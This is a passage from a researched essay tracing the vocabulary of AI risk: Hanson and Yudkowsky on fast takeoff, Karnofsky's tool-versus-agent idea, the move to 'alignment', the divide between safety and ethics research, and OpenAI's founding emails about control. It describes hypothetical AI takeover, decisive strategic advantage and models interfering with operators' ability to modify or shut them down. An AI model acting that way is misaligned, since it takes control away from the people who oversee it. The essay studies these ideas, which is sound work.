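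| Question | What each said | Would the disagreement survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Could one AI get far ahead before others can react? | Hanson: under 1 per cent. Yudkowsky: apparently over 10 | Yes |
| May a group try to get there first? | Both: yes, if somebody worse will otherwise do it | Mostly not |
| Would good intentions stop others from resisting? | Hanson: no. Yudkowsky mainly defended the plan's fairness | Yes, but they hardly argued it |

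Hanson said more than once that he agreed with Yudkowsky about trying to be first, which is surprising after so much talk of war. On 30 November he summarised Yudkowsky's position, including its conclusion that if nobody can prevent other attempts, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with a friendly AI. He wrote that he did not disagree with that conclusion. He doubted the claims behind it, especially the one about speed, but said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if they were true.

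If Hanson had shared Yudkowsky's forecast, he would probably have made the same choice and still called it total war. He meant the phrase as a warning about the harm the plan would do, which he thought could be justified. Yudkowsky took it as an accusation, partly because most people use "declaring war" that way. They might have disagreed about how hard to look for a deal before seizing power, but neither pursued this.

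How others would respond is a factual question that better words could not answer. One commenter argued that nobody had a reason to resist an AI that treated its makers and everyone else alike, since joining the winning side would bring no advantage. That argument would reassure only people who believed the makers' promise of equal treatment and thought the makers could keep it. Nobody in the debate offered evidence about how many people that would be. Yudkowsky had less reason to investigate this because he regarded Friendliness as a mathematical problem that would exist even without the social ones.

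### Carlsmith on "othering"

Hanson later made a related complaint with a new word. He said that people who fear AI "other" the machines, treating them as alien and hostile because they are different, and that "hate" and "intolerance" were not overly strong terms for this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the charge in January 2024, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*

As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Hanson's argument starts with worried people fearing future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to create a future without value. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong, and infers that the extra fear is prejudice. But if the expectations are right, the fear is reasonable. Carlsmith says, for example, that it is fine to be afraid of Bob, who differs from other people in that he likes to murder. As with "total war",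 whether "prejudice" is a fair word depends on a forecast.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for his forecast. Hanson expects AIs to have roughly human values because they will be trained to do roughly human jobs, and he expects law to restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith doubts that this training would give AIs those values, and asks whether the law would still protect humans if AIs held most of the physical power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that intelligent people could unite against everyone else but don't, because they have little in common besides intelligence, and that AIs might be just as divided.

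Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's point that human values will also change, with or without AI. In 2008 Hanson gave the example of uploads who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them survive, which did not seem terrible to him. If our descendants will drift towards values that horrify us, anyone who wants to control the values of AIs seems to have the same reason to control those of future humans. Hanson finds that alarming, and asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not control ours. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have, so our gratitude shows little. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, after reflection, would have been glad. Aristotle might have come to see that slavery was wrong, but Hanson denies that reason caused most such changes, which makes it harder to say why we should welcome the next ones. In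 his next essay Carlsmith called parts of the critique implausible, but said that Hanson was "pointing at a real discomfort".

That is a disagreement about values, and it would remain even if they used neutral words and agreed on a forecast. It also makes newer estimates harder to compare than those of 2008. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the two men's predictions, puts Hanson's chance of AI "doom" below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's above 99. Another points out that they define doom differently, and that Yudkowsky would count as doom some of the futures Hanson is optimistic about. Two people might both see a 1 per cent chance that AI suddenly kills everyone and a 90 per cent chance that AIs gradually replace humanity and settle the stars. If only one of them calls the gradual replacement doom, that person will report a 91 per cent chance of doom and the other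 1 per cent, even though their forecasts are identical.

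## Why did researchers drop "Friendly AI", and whom did the new words win or lose?

While Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over forecasts, other people had to decide whether to join the Singularity Institute, give it money, or accept the names its supporters used for themselves. Some who refused early on objected to the names.

### "Singularitarian"

Robert Bradbury turned down the label "singularitarian" in December 2001, in the exchange that ended with Yudkowsky abandoning the Sysop. He said he did not favour "court politics" and called himself a "romantic" extropian. He thought singularitarians valued faster change for its own sake and did not care what happened to "old" information. Yudkowsky had never heard that definition. He knew two common ones, a person who expects a Singularity and a person who tries to bring one about. Neither implies anything about what should come afterwards. He wrote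 that someone who planned to spend the next million years waterskiing could still help now.

Bradbury had misread the word, but understandably. When Yudkowsky set up his list for Singularitarians in 1999, its rules excluded the question Bradbury wanted to discuss, whether a future was desirable. Bradbury's main objection, to living at the mercy of an overlord, was about the Sysop and would have applied under any name. The label made an existing division look wider than it was, because Bradbury also hoped that people would change themselves as fast as they chose.

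Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, attacked transhumanism from the left in 2007. He had helped to popularise the word "technoprogressive" and might have been an ally of transhumanists such as Hughes who wanted democratic control of technology. On his blog he criticised "superlative" talk, his term for promises of superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. He thought these were new versions of the attributes of God, and that they distracted people from ordinary political questions about who pays for a technology and who benefits. "Superlative" was also a loaded term, because it let him dismiss a forecast for its style, and a prediction can sound religious and still be right. He rejected the transhumanists' forecasts and politics as well as their labels, so the labels were not what drove him away.

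The word "Singularity" did mislead people with no stake in these quarrels. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* he recalled that the interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting the Singularity. Kurzweil's reputation counted against Yudkowsky. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* described Kurzweil's followers as a "cult".

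### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had been much closer to the institute than these critics were. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, paid for the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, and he took the title of Director of Research. He stayed on as an adviser after the institute lost interest in OpenCog. In 2010 he blogged about his AGI project, and readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

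In his answer, which IEET republished, Goertzel gave the belief behind these comments a name, "SIAI's Scary Idea". It holds that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, will very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear published argument for this, so he put one together from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
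2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level.
4. A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible and saw no careful argument for the other three. He wrote that human values had changed many times and were fairly robust, and he expected gradual progress to the point where a hard takeoff became possible. He doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, because a proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of "safe". He wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and learn from how they behaved.

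"Scary Idea" names an argument after the feeling it causes, although Goertzel stated the argument fairly before rejecting it. He listed Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept it, and a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, gives him some support. A participant who had worked with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reported that people there put each link in the chain (AI this century, then a sudden takeoff, then disaster) at between 20 and 80 per cent, and that these multiplied to between 10 and 20 per cent. For example, 60 per cent times 50 per cent times 50 per cent is 15 per cent. On those figures, the chance of disaster if AI arrives is 25 per cent, which is alarming but far from "highly likely".

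The probabilities also determined who could work with whom, because someone who believes that a project has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone can't treat its leader as a colleague with a different method. Still, comparing Goertzel to a mass murderer was a poor way to influence one of the few AGI builders who had listened to the institute. He replied in kind, suggesting that people who held back a beneficial AGI were "killing my grandma". The two sides kept talking. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, and Goertzel began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) with a list of points on which they agreed.

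### Tools and agents

Potential donors complained that the institute was vague, and people kept asking GiveWell, which recommends charities, to evaluate it. In May 2011 GiveWell's co-director, Holden Karnofsky, discussed the institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype and who supported the institute. The two edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. The third person on the call was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He found the framework of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought the concepts would probably not apply to what happened. He said that there might be no bomb, or that the obvious way to defuse it might be the most likely way to set it off.

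A year later Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Even if the institute had built what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. By the institute's own reasoning a small error could be fatal, and he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. If a design rests on 22 separate judgements, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only about 10 per cent (0.9^22).

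Karnofsky wanted a different kind of machine, which he called a "tool". A tool calculates which action would best serve some aim and reports the result, whereas an "agent" makes the same calculation and then acts on it. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Nearly all software keeps calculating separate from acting, so he thought programmers could build a very intelligent tool without writing the instructions that would make it act. The tool could also help them work out how to build a safe agent.

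Tallinn had already answered part of this by email in 2011, arguing that somebody only has to connect a simple "master" program that requests instructions from the tool and follows them, and the combination can act on the world. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. This was close to Hibbard's fear about the owners of AI, and calling the machine a "tool" does nothing to reduce that danger, because whoever controls the tool can still use it this way. The separation between tools and agents did not last in practice either. Developers now build AI agents, and many people want a machine to do the job, not just recommend how to do it.

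Muehlhauser read a draft of the review and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour, but thought that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating.

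Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. By July 2022 it had given the institute over $14.7 million, about 90 per cent of the total from the three funders listed in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Karnofsky had objected to the institute's arguments and competence, so better vocabulary alone would not have answered his objections.

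### A name with no opinions

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to give up the old name when Singularity University acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, because both organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their brands. It chose a general name, like those of university departments, because researchers had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". One supporter, in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, agreed that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange associations.

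The institute changed its activities as well as its wording, though it described its mission as unchanged. It had handed over its conference and passed its rationality training to another group, and in February MIRI (2013) described a recent shift away from "movement-building". An academic who became more willing to deal with MIRI after 2013 may therefore have liked either the name or the mathematics.

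### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

MIRI kept using "Friendly AI" for nearly two years after changing its own name. A contributor from MIRI wrote in *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?* that drafts of its research agenda still used the phrase on 23 October 2014 but said "aligned AI" by 20 November. He remembered that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had suggested "alignment" that year. Another contributor asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name of the problem. *[Resolved] Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* traces the term to Russell's phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay of November 2014, and finds "value alignment" in a little-noticed paper from 2002.

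Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, explained why he preferred "alignment". He wanted to suggest that people have to point an AI somewhere, as they do a rocket once they have built it. "Control problem", which Bostrom used, sounded to him as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. He thought "AI safety" made the subject sound like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down, and he thought good results should also be part of what it means to build an advanced AI. A commenter quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* gave a simpler explanation for the change, which was that the technical meaning of "friendly" was fairly different from the plain one and this confused people.

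The new word also made it easy to ask whose interests an AI served, because an AI can be aligned with anybody, whereas a Friendly AI had to be good for humanity. In 2014 MIRI still called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016, its research agenda used "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the interests of the operators. Researchers could now distinguish an AI that faithfully serves a bank, the case that had worried Hibbard, from one that destroys the world by mistake. They could also work on alignment for years without deciding whose interests should count, which suited engineers but left out the main question for someone with Hibbard's concerns.

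"Alignment" spread slowly. The researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016 while still preferring "AI control", and it became common only in 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum adopted it. Russell himself moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the control problem". In one discussion, someone who taught the subject to economics students at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because newcomers understood it. Another participant had only heard people from the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, insist on "alignment". A contributor to *Don't call it AI alignment* thought the word was a good term for the technical work, but noted that it could be confused with "value alignment", Russell's narrower phrase.

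### Did the words bring people in?

The phrase that won the most signatures in this period was "robust and beneficial". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI both. Hardly anyone is against robustness or benefit, and people could sign without believing in a hard takeoff. Russell signed, as did Peter Norvig of Google, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The research priorities attached to the letter included law, ethics and jobs as well as the control of very capable machines. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

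Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, sees all this as a rebranding of transhumanism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Gleiberman calls it a Trojan horse for transhumanist ideas. She points to a 2002 strategy paper in which Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety and fairness. On her account, the change from "Friendly AI" to "AI safety" was part of a shift in which transhumanists replaced their optimism with warnings of catastrophe while still promoting the same technologies.

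MIRI's market research supports Gleiberman's claim that people chose names to win over outsiders. The evidence fits less well with the idea that the fear was a tactic. In 2001, the year before Hughes's paper, Yudkowsky had already published a long work on how a self-improving AI could go wrong. The readers who attacked Goertzel in 2010 wanted him to stop building, so they were unlikely to be promoting AGI. Gleiberman's point about people combining warning with building is better supported. MIRI's stated mission assumed that smarter-than-human intelligence would be created, and Amodei went on to run a company that builds advanced AI.

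Amodei's case also suggests that researchers wanted more than a new name. Five years after he complained that "friendly" and "unfriendly" were too vague, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe it as the paper that turned philosophical worries into a technical agenda. It named five problems: harmful side effects, systems that cheat on their reward, supervision of tasks too large for people to check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. Researchers could run experiments on these problems in an ordinary machine-learning laboratory, which had not been possible for Friendliness in 2001.

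Progress in machine learning probably explains more of the growth than the change of words does. AI ethics also grew enormously, although its researchers had no embarrassing term like "Friendly AI" to drop. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. If dropping the old vocabulary had been the main cause, safety should have outgrown ethics. The comparison is rough, because ethics had its own conferences and safety had generous donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. But money did not lead research in any simple way. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a record of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that the two usually came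 years apart.

The new words did make it easier to join. A professor could put "robust and beneficial AI" on a grant application in 2015 without having to explain the Singularity.

### "Safety" and "ethics"

Those two words only later became the names of opposing sides. The 2015 letter covered both subjects, and *Activism by the AI Community* still put them under one heading in 2020. It listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, beside the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. But by then many researchers in each group saw the other as competitors.

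Ethics researchers say that talk of superintelligence takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and add that such talk makes victims wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on racial and gender bias in facial analysis, wrote in Wired that effective altruists were pushing a "dangerous brand" of AI safety. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the field's ideas to transhumanism, including the Extropians. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes AI ethics as taking shape around principles such as fairness and accountability, and giving a central place to the communities that AI affects.

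The usual complaint from safety researchers is that ethics research produces advice nobody can implement. A call for "justice", for example, does not tell an engineer what to change in a model. Some exchanges have been more hostile. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites critics who accuse the founders of AI safety of malign intent and people who dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers".

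The safety community's habits made it hard for outsiders to join. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustained itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites that study for the point that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also risked making everyone think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

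The choice of "safety" added to the resentment. In ordinary English the word covers any harm, so people who had spent years on biased hiring software could reasonably ask why their work did not count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think it should. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they favour defining AI safety as work that aims to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause, and they regret the habit of reserving the term for catastrophes from future systems. Their definition would make the name fairer, but a foundation would still have to decide how to divide its money between fixing hiring software and preventing extinction.

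*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) argues that the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings, chiefly the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. It recommends that they unite against "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Roytburg and Miller's figures give some support to the claim that the fields need not compete for resources. Of the 102,329 papers they began with, 6,442, or about 6 per cent, concerned ethics, safety or both. Both fields could double in size and still leave 87 per cent of the research to other topics. Attention is harder to expand, since newspapers have limited front-page space.

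### How wide is the gap?

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2 per cent. These two percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields, which means 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, stayed within one field. Since these two groups alone reproduce the overall figure, it appears to leave out anyone who has worked on both subjects. That was 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, though this share may be too high, because a single keyword from the other field's list was enough to count.

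The same study found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which the researchers took as a sign of fragility. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors. Another result is more informative. In the real data, 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, against 21.5 per cent with random labels. So the gap is real, but smaller than "over 80 per cent" suggests.

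Part of the reason safety and ethics researchers seldom write together may be that they attend different conferences, which would make joint papers rare even if they had no quarrel. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences and notes that most peer-reviewed technical safety work appears at the large machine-learning and language conferences. The three ethics conferences supplied only 2.5 per cent of the papers.

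Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Reject the other field's approach | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Set the two side by side without connecting them | 1.36% | 2.71% |
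| Connect the two fields' problems | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Only 163 papers rejected the other field's approach, compared the two or connected them. The remaining 95.4 per cent hardly engaged with the other field, and most never mentioned it. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to reject the other field's approach, but the numbers were small, about 26 papers against 6. The scoring is also uncertain, because when the researchers scored a sample themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

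Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4 per cent "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't show that it is deliberate. A paper on handling noisy sensors in robots will not mention racial bias in lending, and its authors may have no opinion about AI ethics. We would need the same figures for two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well to know whether 95.4 per cent is unusual.

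The papers that do engage more often deal with values. Moral reasoning is a topic in 31 per cent of the papers that connect the fields and 31 per cent of those that attack, compared with about 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. Researchers who connect the fields use safety techniques to work on whose values an AI should have. Some of the critics question whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target for an AI, as Yudkowsky had hoped to do with CEV.

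## Which of the old words do AI companies use?

While researchers divided over "safety" and "ethics", private companies were building the most capable AI systems. Some of the companies' founders had met people from the old mailing lists, accepted money from them or read Bostrom.

Shane Legg, one of the three founders of the London company DeepMind, had the closest ties. He worked for Goertzel in New York around 2000 and later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him. His 2008 doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for it, according to the biographical entry *Shane Legg*. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit. They approached Peter Thiel, who had funded the institute, and he became an early investor in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn also invested, and in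 2021 he led an early funding round for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei co-founded. Tallinn and Amodei had spoken with Karnofsky by phone ten years earlier.

OpenAI's founders came to the subject later, largely through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog early the next year.

### A new term for a winning lead

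In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept "singleton" and added "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A project could have such a lead and decide not to use it. Having separate terms for the lead and the world order that might follow would have helped Hanson and Yudkowsky in their argument about the magic ring.

One of Bostrom's examples was the atomic bomb. Only the United States had it from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent people wanted the country to use its monopoly to stop others from building their own. The United States proposed international control instead, and did not attack when the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would hold back for the same reasons, since it might not have a human government's aversion to risk or internal disagreements.

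Whether any project gets a decisive lead depends partly on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before the second project's takeoff starts. If it lasts five years, the second project's takeoff starts when the leader is only a tenth of the way through, and everyone else has time to copy the leader's work, steal it or object to it.

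"Decisive strategic advantage" sounds like a military term, and it neither praises nor condemns whoever has the advantage. But it makes people ask which side will get it, and a reader with a rival in mind may decide to hurry. Bostrom wanted projects to collaborate, and he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ideals.

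### The founders' emails

OpenAI's founders had both reactions. Their emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's own replies, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, puts them in order. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Yudkowsky and den Otter had reasoned similarly about different rivals in 1999.

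In June Altman described the aim as AI for "individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future". The technology would be used for the good of the world, and a board of five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz as its members. One commenter on the archive jokingly attributed this plan to Lenin. Hughes had made a similar comparison about CEV in 2010.

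That December Musk drafted an announcement saying that AI should evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". An hour later Altman sent back a version that dropped this phrase, kept the idea that AI should extend "individual human wills", and added that it should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk's phrase resembles CEV, although he did not mention extrapolating anybody's wishes. Another commenter worried that serving each individual separately would let sadists torture simulated people in private, a concern Yudkowsky had raised when arguing for the Sysop.

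In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk how he proposed to explain the approach to *Wired*. He thought that if many AIs were roughly equal in ability, the rest could restrain any one that behaved badly. Den Otter had hoped for the same kind of balance among the members of his upload club. Brockman's version included far more people, but it also depended on nobody getting far ahead.

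The archive shows how one of the lists' terms reached these founders. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk "Should AI Be Open?", a post from the blog Slate Star Codex, whose author had earlier written for LessWrong. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the article was about a "hard takeoff". He wrote that if one occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person who had a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

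Here the forecast behind one of the listed terms supported a decision about strategy. Sutskever also gave recruitment as a reason for publishing in the meantime.

The word "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, may have helped end Musk's friendship with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. According to a New York Times account quoted in the archive's comments, Page called Musk this when they argued at a party. Page was happy for digital minds to compete with people. Musk later said the insult was "the last straw". It was an early form of Hanson's complaint that people worried about AI "other" the machines. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Page did not take safety seriously enough, but one commenter suspected that Musk would have found another reason to start his own project.

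### "An AGI dictatorship"

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He quoted nothing from DeepMind to support this. The phrase, which echoes a fantasy novel, describes one kind of singleton.

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that they needed far more money, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Brockman reported that Musk seemed unwilling to move from a share of 50 to 60 per cent. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between them, told Musk on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk being largely in control for the first two or three years.

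On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the right to appoint four directors. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would have three seats, and the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16. Four seats out of 16 would give Musk a quarter of the votes, but his appointees would have a majority on the first board of seven. He also proposed that nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so once he had filled his seats, the board could grow only with his appointees' consent.

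A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They therefore argued against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

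Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI remained a non-profit at first. Musk left its board in 2018, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm with Altman as chief executive.

The "dictator" in this email is a person, whereas critics on the lists had mostly used "despot" and "dictator" for the machine. Sutskever and Brockman assumed that an AGI would do what the company's controller wanted. Hibbard had feared this in 2003, and Yudkowsky had thought it impossible.

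The word "dictatorship" was effective because they were turning Musk's own accusation against him. The word probably did not create their concern, since Zilis had passed on the same objection three weeks earlier without using it. They also admitted that the hope of financial return had kept them from pressing the point, and that they had not seriously considered what success would mean "because it seemed so hubristic". In the same email they questioned Altman's motives, asking why the CEO title mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals.

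At the 2026 trial, Brockman repeated the phrase "unilateral, absolute control", according to NeuronFeed's *Musk v OpenAI trial enters week two as Brockman testifies*. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Altman also testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so.

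The 2017 email is better evidence than Altman and Brockman's testimony, because they testified while defending themselves against Musk's claims, whereas Brockman helped write the email when they had no lawsuit to win. Musk accused the two of "stealing the charity" to enrich themselves, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). In May the jury rejected his claim, which Tabios (2026) put at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was about the company's move away from its original mission, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Musk would have given up control.

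### From "dictatorship" to "concentration of power"

In public, OpenAI used milder words. In its 2018 Charter, the company promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The words "takeover", "dictatorship" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the Charter. "Unduly" allows some concentration, and the company did not say who would decide how much was too much.

In the Charter, OpenAI also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Yudkowsky had told den Otter in 1999 that he would count den Otter's success as his own, and the Charter turned a similar attitude into a commitment. The promise would reduce the pressure to cut corners at the end of a race. But if every careful company made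 and kept it, they would all end up helping one leader, which would concentrate power.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, Altman warned about an autocratic regime with a "decisive superintelligence lead", which is close to Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". He also preferred a slow "takeoff" to a fast one. He mentioned OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which was meant to reduce the incentive to take dangerous risks for profit. Bostrom had suggested in his book that companies promise to share any enormous profits with humanity. OpenAI gave up its cap when it restructured in 2025.

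In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made the question of power more prominent. He wrote that a small handful of companies could control superintelligence, or people could hold power in a decentralised way. He said OpenAI would resist consolidating power "in the hands of the few", a phrase he had also put in the 2015 draft. He wanted democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, to make key decisions. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the document as more political than the Charter and less about a future AGI. Altman said OpenAI expected to collaborate with other AGI projects at times, but he did not repeat the promise to stop competing.

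Google DeepMind, as the company is now called, has used more technical language. A 2025 paper on AGI safety by Legg and his colleagues sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The company's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Such interference is much of what people on the lists feared from an AI takeover, but an engineer can test for it without imagining the AI as a ruler. This description doesn't cover operators who misuse a perfectly obedient system.

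### A constitution against takeover

Anthropic still uses the word "takeover". In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its AI, Claude, describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution treats a global takeover as one of the worst possible outcomes, whether by rogue AIs or by a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately. It includes Anthropic and its employees among the people who might do this.

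Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to help "kill or disempower" humanity, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). Semafor was reminded of Asimov's laws of robotics, which Yudkowsky had used in 2001 as an example of rules that only sound unbreakable. Claude must also refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *California Law Review*'s *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this rule and calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind that any company has published.

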